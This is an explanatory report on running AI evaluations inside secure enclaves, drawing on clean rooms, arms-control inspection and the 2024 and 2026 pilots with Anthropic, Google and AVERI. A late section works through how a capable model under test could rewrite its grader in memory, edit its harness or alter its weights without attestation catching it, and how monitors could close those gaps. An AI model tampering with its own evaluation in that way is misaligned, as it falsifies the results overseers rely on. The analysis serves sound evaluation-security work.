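The smaller ε is, the less a score reveals about any one question. For a count of correct answers, the program can provide this protection by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of √2/ε. At ε = 1, that is about 1.4 questions out of 400, which hardly affects the score. At ε = 0.1, it is about 14 questions, or 3.5 percentage points. Repeated runs weaken the protection, and ten runs at ε = 0.1 together give the same guarantee as one run at ε = 1.

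The calculation assumes that replacing one question changes the count by at most one. Hidden inference code can break this assumption by failing every later question once it recognises a particular one. The count would then fall by hundreds, too much for the noise to hide. Running the hidden code afresh for each question, as described earlier, restores the assumption.

### Rules that advertisers live with

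In AWS Clean Rooms, each company attaches a rule to its own data, and AWS applies the strictest one. If one company requires at least 100 distinct customers behind every row of results and the other requires 150, the threshold is 150. A custom query that uses both companies' data can't run unless both have allowed it.

AWS's *Aggregation analysis rule* gives an example in which two companies finish by reviewing the query logs to check that the queries matched their agreement. Evaluation designs focus much more on approval beforehand. A review after each run would take little effort and could reveal a run that nobody had agreed to.

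AWS silently removes rows that fall below the threshold. This protects customers, since a notice would reveal that a small group exists. Doing the same in an evaluation would be dangerous, because a regulator who saw no score for questions on cyberattacks might assume that the evaluator never tested for them. The policy should list every category and mark the withheld ones.

Clean rooms have also moved closer to model testing. AWS (2024) introduced a service that lets an advertiser run its own secret model on a publisher's data. Ten months later, AWS (2025) added error summaries, which include the type of error, the message and the line of code where it happened. The companies agree who receives the summaries and whether to remove personal information and numbers from them. The addition suggests that customers, like MedPerf's users, struggled to fix programs they couldn't watch. Releasing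 only "run failed", as advised earlier, is safest, but two organisations that work together for years will probably want more detail and could agree on a fixed list of error codes in advance.

ManaTEE is the clean room closest to the running example. Sun and Choi's *ManaTEE* describes how a model owner can prove a score without revealing the model. The enclave runs an agreed script and signs the result together with hashes of the model and script. The demonstration uses a popular public evaluation tool, so the questions need not be secret. The paper claims that even a malicious script can't extract the model, but a script can hide information in the results it is allowed to return. Sun and Choi also want to assure recipients that nobody cherry-picked the result, but a signature on a single run can't do that.

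Sun and Choi say that the signed data includes a nonce, but in their example the report's nonce field contains a hash of the model. That hash is the same every time the model runs, so it can't show that a report is new.

### The FTC's warning

In a November 2024 blog post, US Federal Trade Commission staff warned that most data clean rooms do not protect privacy by default. These services often give both parties full access to all the data until the companies set up restrictions. A clean room also adds another place from which data can leak. The staff give the example of a service without mandatory two-factor authentication, where one stolen password could expose millions of people's data.

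The post concerns consumer data, but its point about defaults also applies to evaluations. An owner could truthfully announce that an outside body tested its model in an enclave, even if the release policy sent every question back to the owner in the logs. To check whether the test was confidential, a reader needs the policy file and its hash as well as the announcement. The FTC staff also note that using a clean room does not excuse an unlawful disclosure, and that the agency has acted against companies that overstated their security, including Zoom in 2020.

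### People who check every output

Trusted research environments are secure computer systems in which approved researchers can study health, tax or census records but can't copy anything out. Britain's Office for National Statistics runs one. Clean rooms rely on automatic rules, but in a trusted research environment, trained staff check each table a researcher wants to publish for figures that could identify someone. A typical rule is that each figure must be based on at least ten people.

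The staff also look for problems that a threshold misses. If one table covers 52 patients and a later one covers the same group without one person, both pass the rule of ten, but subtracting one from the other reveals that person's record. Similarly, if an evaluation releases a score of 287 on all 400 questions and then a score of 286 after the evaluator drops question 17, the owner learns that its model got question 17 right. A checker who keeps a record of earlier releases can notice this, and so can a release gate that compares each request with past ones.

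The practice shows that checking results after the fact does not have to become a veto over unwelcome findings. The staff judge whether a table could identify someone and have no stake in whether a drug works, which supports the earlier suggestion of a checker who works for neither side.

Human checking is slow and works best on small tables with an obvious meaning, not on 400 long answers. Automatic rules are enough for a fixed set of scores. Human checkers are most useful for the written summaries that evaluators want to share with owners.

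### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

Arms control has a longer history of measuring secret objects. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on the Trilateral Initiative, which sought a way for IAEA inspectors to verify plutonium from nuclear weapons. The shape and exact composition of the plutonium pieces were secret. The two countries could not reveal these details to the inspectors, who come from many countries, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others make such weapons.

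The partners' answer was an information barrier. A detector measures the radiation from a closed container, and a computer inside a shielded cabinet compares the measurements with agreed limits. The inspector sees only a green or red light for each property. The properties were:

- whether the container held plutonium
- whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, with at most one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239
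- whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum

Three lights can reveal at most three bits per measurement. The limits must be final before the first container arrives, for the same reason that an evaluation's pass mark must be fixed before the first run. The initiative ended without an agreement in force, so routine IAEA inspections have never used information barriers of this kind.

Britain and Norway began working together on warhead inspection in 2007. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear-armed host and Britain played a non-nuclear state sending inspectors. Engineers from the two countries designed the information barrier together, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for plutonium. The exercise tested procedures between teams whose distrust was part of the role-play.

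### Certification and authentication

The hardest part of a warhead inspection is agreeing on the measuring device. The host needs to certify that the device can't reveal anything secret, and the inspector needs to authenticate it by checking that it measures correctly and that the host can't turn the light green at will.

If one side builds the measuring device or keeps it overnight for checks, the other side has less reason to trust it. The host has to worry about a hidden memory chip that records the full measurement, and the inspector about a hidden switch. Once the device has measured a real warhead, the host won't let the inspector take it away, because traces of the measurement might remain inside.

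A common proposal is random selection. Suppose the host builds ten identical devices, and the inspector picks one at random to use and two others to take home and dismantle. The host's best strategy is to tamper with three, which gives it a 17.5% chance that the inspector uses a doctored device and dismantles only sound ones. If the inspector dismantles five, the host's best chance falls to 10%. The host could still escape detection in one inspection, but a treaty would involve many, and being caught would have serious consequences.

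Enclaves solve the software half of this conflict better than inspection devices do. The harness is public and copying it reveals no secret, so the owner and the evaluator can each study their own copy for as long as they like and, in arms control terms, both certify and authenticate it. Remote attestation then shows that the machine loaded the same software, so nobody needs to take away the machine that held the weights.

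On hardware, the comparison with warhead inspection counts against enclaves. Arms inspectors want simple parts from a source that neither side controls. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor with a few thousand transistors, because its designers could not have planned a back door for warhead inspections decades later. An AI evaluation needs a current processor and GPU with billions of transistors and partly secret firmware. Neither side can usefully take these apart, so both rely on the manufacturer. Two companies may reasonably accept that, but rival governments testing each other's models probably would not, especially if the chips came from one of their countries.

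A green light also doesn't prove that the container holds a warhead, since any suitable lump of plutonium would pass. Inspectors could instead compare each object with a genuine warhead that they picked at random from a deployed missile. An evaluator could similarly pick a random server from those already serving customers and check that the model on it has the committed hash. Like the earlier protocol for linking customers' answers to a tested model, this requires the owner to serve customers from enclaves.

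### Where the precedents stop

In nearly all of these precedents, both sides can inspect at least one of the programs. MedPerf's committee writes the scoring code, advertisers approve each other's queries, and British and Norwegian engineers designed their device together. None of them had to run an owner's secret inference code next to an evaluator's secret grader. Their long use therefore supports the advice to keep the grader public and put the secrets in data, but it offers almost no evidence that it is safe for both sides to redact their code.

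Legal protection also differs. A hospital that leaks records may break privacy laws, and Karargyris and colleagues insist that technical measures should not replace those obligations. They want MedPerf to include standard legal terms that forbid, for instance, extracting training data from a model, because separate data agreements often take several months or more. Evaluators could adopt a similar standard contract right away. But test questions rarely contain personal data, so a leak would usually only be a breach of contract, and the evaluator would have to discover and prove it without help from the signed records.

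## Pilots between AI developers and outside evaluators, 2024 to 2026

AI developers and outside evaluators may have to run two secret programs side by side, which hospitals, advertisers and arms inspectors rarely had to do. Two published pilots show their progress so far. In 2024, OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) and Anthropic rehearsed an evaluation using public stand-ins for both secrets. In 2026, Google let two outside evaluators run secret prompts on one of its Gemini models without giving them the weights.

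### The 2024 rehearsal

Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public language model, in place of one of its own. AISI hosted five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of a confidential test. Trask and colleagues were less interested in the strength of the hardware than in whether two organisations could agree on a computation that used both their secrets. The process ran as follows:

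1. Each organisation set up a PySyft server on its own small cluster of machines and uploaded its asset, along with an invented mock version.
2. The organisations changed their firewall rules so that their servers and the enclave could reach each other, and both sides approved each connection.
3. A researcher studied the mocks, wrote the evaluation in Python and submitted it with policies on its inputs, outputs and running conditions.
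4. Reviewers on each side read the code and the policies separately. They could also check the enclave's attestation.
5. Both sides signed the code and approved the run.
6. The researcher started the run, and the model and the questions travelled to the enclave over an encrypted channel.
7. The researcher alone received the result, and the enclave shut down.

A shared log recorded every action in the project, so either side could look up what the other had done.

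The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using an AMD processor with SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100, whose confidential mode was still in public beta. Services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation reports, so Microsoft both hosted the enclave and helped verify it. This is less worrying than it would be if Microsoft had owned the model or the questions. Trask and colleagues point out that anyone the parties trust could run such a service.

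The rehearsal provided little evidence about security because it involved no confidential assets. OpenMined later said that it produced useful feedback on missing features but did not achieve the main goal of having two organisations protect genuinely confidential assets.

### What the 28 minutes measured

The 2024 test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. People spent 1 minute and 11 seconds of that waiting for the machines and the remaining 96% reaching agreement. Trask and colleagues think ordinary engineering can reduce the waiting time, and they see the time spent reaching agreement as their main finding.

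The 28 minutes are a minimum because they leave out internal approvals, which would include legal and security reviews and could easily take weeks. Trask and colleagues planned to judge the method on trust, ease of use and how long each organisation needed to collect its approvals for the pilot, but they give no figure for the approvals. The post has 33 authors, 28 of them from OpenMined, four from Anthropic and one from AISI. Most of them presumably built software that later tests can reuse, so the number is a rough sign of how much work the first attempt took, not how much each evaluation would take.

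Approval would also take longer with real code. In the earlier example, the evaluator's engineer had 1,850 visible lines to read, which would take each reader more than nine hours at 200 lines an hour, a common rule of thumb for careful review. The number of test questions hardly affects review time, because the reviewers read the code and not the test. Machine time would increase as well, since 140 gigabytes of weights take over two minutes to send at one gigabyte a second, and the slowest version of the 400-question test took 72 minutes. The work done by people would probably still take up most of the total time.

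OpenMined had reason to expect this. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, by a designer who led the non-profit's PyGrid platform, is based on interviews and workshops held between 2021 and 2023 with AI labs, campaign groups, policy advisers and academics. Collaborations struggled even when the enclave worked, because people found the approval process burdensome, were unsure how the software would enforce a policy, and couldn't interpret low-level security guarantees. The designer responded with prototypes such as a voting page, where each organisation could see a computation's purpose and conditions and vote yes or no. The designer is assessing their own work and reports no measurements, but the account is consistent with what happened on the 2024 call.

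People on that call said they would like something as simple as the lock icon browsers show for secure websites. The 2026 paper on the Gemini pilot adopts this as a goal for the whole industry. The lock icon works on the web because browser makers decide which certificate authorities to trust, and users accept their choice. For enclaves, someone would have to decide which measurements, firmware versions and attestation services qualify for the icon. An icon that meant only "attestation succeeded" would probably have appeared in the Gemini pilot too, even though the evaluator there depended on the model's owner in ways the icon would not show.

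### Secret weights and secret prompts on Google's cloud

On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by two outside bodies. The first was AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits of leading AI models, founded by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*). Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Trask and colleagues give hardly any details of this second test, so the technical evidence is about AVERI's.

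AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for each language. The pilot drew on a reserve set that no model had ever processed, which matters because an enclave can't restore the secrecy of a prompt that has already passed through a developer's API. The topics included chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

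The enclave was only one of the protections keeping these prompts secret. A leak through an outside supplier or a laptop at AVERI would have been as damaging as one through Google. Suppliers had written the prompts under strict non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons did not share them widely, even with the working groups that define its hazards, which include AVERI representatives. AVERI encrypted the prompts before the run and decrypted them and the model's answers afterwards.

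The two pilots differed in most of the respects that affect trust.

| | 2024 rehearsal | AVERI's run in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with secret weights but on public sale |
| Test | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, public | Secret AILuminate prompts, number not published |
| Processor and GPU | AMD SEV-SNP, one NVIDIA H100 | Intel TDX, one NVIDIA H100 |
| Host | Microsoft | Google, which also owned the model |
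| Attestation checked by | Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services | Google's services, with NVIDIA's toolkit for the GPU |
| Inference code | Open to both sides | Partly closed to the evaluator |
| Results sent to | The researcher who wrote the test | AVERI |

Google's usual model server ran inside the enclave, next to PySyft. Other programs reached it through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on one machine without using a network. But only the sandbox or the operating system can prevent the server from opening its own network connections, and Trask and colleagues don't describe what restrictions they placed on it.

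The published set-up also suggests an upper limit on the model's size. The machine type has a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and Google loaded the weights uncompressed. If all the weights were in GPU memory, the model has at most 40 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 80 billion at one byte each. This limit does not hold if part of the model stayed in the CPU's memory, but an owner who wants to hide a model's size should also leave the machine type out of the public report.

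### What AVERI had to take on trust

Both sides had to approve the code before it would run. AVERI could not read all of it because Gemini's software includes Google's own versions of some operations, but AVERI accepted the arrangement.

Custom low-level functions are a serious difficulty for approving redacted code through a list of permitted operations, because the checker has no rule for them. Large developers have good reason to write such functions, perhaps for speed, so the Gemini case may be typical. Trask and colleagues plan to revisit the problem. They also want to try deferred execution, in which the evaluator's program describes a computation and the owner's software later runs it on the real model. That would help Google by hiding more of the model's architecture from the evaluator, but it wouldn't let the evaluator see any more of Google's code.

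AVERI also could not fully check the operating system. Outsiders can't reproduce Google's individual builds of Confidential Space, so AVERI had to rely on the reference values that Google publishes.

Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in Google. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, but because Google attested to its own machine, it could have issued a false report without help from Intel, the chip maker.

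Isaac and colleagues write that they can "cryptographically verify" that the prompts and the model remain private to their owners. The evidence does not fully support this claim for the prompts, because attestation can show which software started but not what an unread part of that software does with a prompt. AVERI relied on Google's word about that part.

The enclave still protected AVERI's prompts better than an ordinary API test with a promise not to keep logs. On production servers, a prompt can end up in a log because somebody forgot to change a setting. In the enclave, a prompt could have reached Google only if the software had a fault or if someone at Google had planted code, issued a false report or attacked the machine. Trask and colleagues also stress accidental contamination more than any other danger, and they had little reason to fear theft in this case. If a test's result could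 delay a launch, an evaluator would want an independent host, its own check of the chip's signature, and a third party to read the closed code.

An evaluator may not be able to insist on these terms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators face a lopsided balance of power and possible conflicts of interest because no uniform rules govern their work. AVERI's funding shows that the two sides can be close. According to The Decoder, it has received donations from employees of leading AI companies, whom Brundage describes as people who want more accountability. Nothing suggests that this influenced the pilot. An evaluator that refuses to run unread code may get no access, so agreeing to run it doesn't prove that the evaluator found it safe.

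### Aggregate scores in the diagram, raw answers in the test

Trask and colleagues' diagram of the method shows the evaluator receiving only aggregate metrics, but AVERI's staff received the full answers and graded them by hand. Trask and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Raw answers were the better choice for this test. If the closed inference code had hidden a prompt in an answer, the prompt would only have gone back to AVERI. AVERI could also see whether the model had produced dangerous text, a refusal or nonsense, which it could not have learned from a single number.

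Using human graders narrowed what the pilot tested. AILuminate normally relies on a tuned ensemble of grading models, so AVERI's grades may not be comparable with other systems' AILuminate grades unless someone has checked that people and the ensemble agree. Because people did the grading outside the enclave, the pilot also didn't have to run a secret grader beside a secret model or limit what a grader could send out. The general scheme lets both sides hide code from each other, but only Google is known to have done so in this run.

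Hand grading also doesn't scale. At two minutes per answer, one person needs about 13 hours for 400 answers and 400 hours for all 12,000 private prompts. Running a full AILuminate test in an enclave would require putting the grading ensemble inside, which neither pilot did. The ensemble would need room on a GPU and Google's approval.

### Whether a model that tampers would stop the machine

Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt if a highly capable model altered its harness, weights or sandbox, perhaps during a test of its hacking skills. Evaluators would value such a safeguard. NPR describes incidents in which AI systems acted improperly or in ways their developers had not expected.

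However, the machine hashes each layer of software only as it loads. Suppose that a model with permission to run commands starts tampering 20 minutes into a test. The outcome depends on what it changes:

- If it rewrites the grader in memory so that every answer counts as correct, the measurement stays the same, because nothing hashes the grader again. A new attestation report would still show the approved value.
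- If it edits the harness on disk and forces a restart, the machine measures the edited version. The value no longer matches, and the evaluator's key stays locked. The test fails safely, but only because of the restart.
- If it alters the weights, the boot measurement can't reveal this, because the weights arrived as encrypted data after the machine had started. Only another comparison with the owner's commitment would expose the change.

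Attestation does not itself halt anything in any of these cases. It produces a signed statement, which the participants check before they send their data. If an altered report appeared later, the questions and the weights would already be inside the enclave.

Software could supply the missing safeguard. Intel TDX has measurement registers that programs can add to during a run, but a model that controls the program recording the measurements could leave out its own changes. A monitor in a more privileged layer, or in a separate virtual machine, could hash the harness every few seconds and stop the run if the hash changed. The model might still change the harness and restore it between two checks, so it is safer to make the harness read-only using a control the model cannot reach. The Gemini run provides no evidence on any of this because the model only answered prompts and could not edit files.

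### How much one successful run can show

The pilot showed that a large developer could put proprietary weights into an enclave with prompts the developer was not supposed to see, that an outside evaluator could obtain answers, and that lawyers and security staff on both sides could agree to the arrangement. The 2024 rehearsal had left this uncertain, and no design or proof could have established it. The pilot was a cautious first step, because anyone could already buy access to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the cheapest model in its family.

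A case report is much weaker evidence that the secrets stayed secret. A theft of the prompts would have left no trace in the results, so the team could have written the same report whether or not one occurred. Trask and colleagues do not describe any attempt to break the system, such as a deliberately dishonest model server or a false attestation report. All 30 of the paper's authors belong to organisations that took part. Half work at Google and most of the others at OpenMined, which makes the software.

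The report also does not state how often such tests fail. AVERI's run and Singapore's both succeeded, but they are unlikely to be a fair sample, because organisations tend to announce the pilots that work. Even if they were, two successes in two attempts would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 78% at the usual 95% confidence level.

More surprisingly, the report doesn't include the evaluation's result. Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical paper, but that paper gives no score, number of prompts or example of how AVERI judged an answer. Trask and colleagues also report no comparison between the model in the enclave and the one customers use. Running a few public practice prompts on both would have been easy and would have shown whether the enclave changed the model's behaviour. AVERI may know the answer, but outsiders can't learn anything about Gemini's safety from the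 paper.

The paper's figure for how much confidential computing slows the model, less than 5%, comes from a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which makes the GPU. The 2024 pilot relied on a similar figure. Neither team measured the slowdown, and later measurements of language models writing text found speed losses of 33% to 63%, depending on the set-up. This makes little difference for 400 answers. But answering all 12,000 private prompts one at a time, with 200 tokens per answer, would take a server that normally writes 50 tokens a second about 14 hours with a 5% loss and 36 hours with a 63% loss.

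The paper also gives no figures for staff time, so its claim that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck is still supported only by the single call in 2024. For 2026, Trask and colleagues say only that the work required a great deal of coordination. OpenMined thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff for dealing with unfamiliar infrastructure, which suggests that the work took far more than 28 minutes. An evaluator planning a similar test would find a log of those hours more useful than another estimate of GPU overhead.

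An enclave can keep 400 test questions fresh, but even perfect confidentiality doesn't ensure that the questions are good. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the setting of the test.

### Work by the US standards agency

The US government has begun to study the method too. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a cooperative research and development agreement on 27 March 2026. Under such an agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment, but not money, to joint research. CAISI and OpenMined will use PySyft and its successors to run evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential, for reasons that may include national security.

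The agreement looks broader than the Gemini pilot. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring, for example, how much AI improves workers' productivity. That would mean analysing companies' private records as well as secret test questions. The announcement states only aims. OpenMined has some experience with one-sided versions of the problem. Its *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a project in which an outside evaluator worked out its queries on mock data before running them on a developer's private training data.

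CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and its separate work with Scale AI has produced DualChem, a test that would suit an enclave well. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the test's value depends on no model having seen the questions. Scale has already tested about 30 frontier models on it, and any run that went through a developer's own servers exposed the questions to that developer.

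Running such a test in enclaves would take more negotiation than the Gemini pilot, because every developer whose models Scale wanted to test would have to approve the code. If discussions took 27 minutes per developer, as in 2024, ten developers would require four and a half hours of calls, not counting legal work or reading each developer's closed code. A shared harness that all the developers accept, like the scoring code MedPerf's committee writes for every hospital, would greatly reduce the negotiation. PySyft could then handle the approvals, but someone would still have to persuade competing companies to agree on one program.

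### Tests between governments

Singapore's institute is a government body, so a government has already used the protocol with real secrets on both sides. However, it was invited to test the model by Google, an American company that had good reason to want the test to work. None of these pilots involved two governments, let alone two rival ones. Isaac and colleagues say the method will become particularly important for government bodies, among others.

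Brundage and more than 30 other researchers have proposed a scale of "AI Assurance Levels". As The Decoder describes it, the scale runs from today's limited outside testing at Level 1 to "treaty-grade" assurance at Level 4. Rivals would need Level 4, which would be strong enough to support an international agreement.

If two states copied the Gemini pilot's arrangement, the government being tested would run the machine, supply an operating system that nobody else can rebuild, sign the attestation and ask the other side to accept some code without reading it. The 2024 layout would be a better starting point because its host had no stake in the test. Two governments could repeat the 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2 and a few public questions without risking any secrets. They would learn whether their officials can agree on a host in a third country and on who checks the chip's report.
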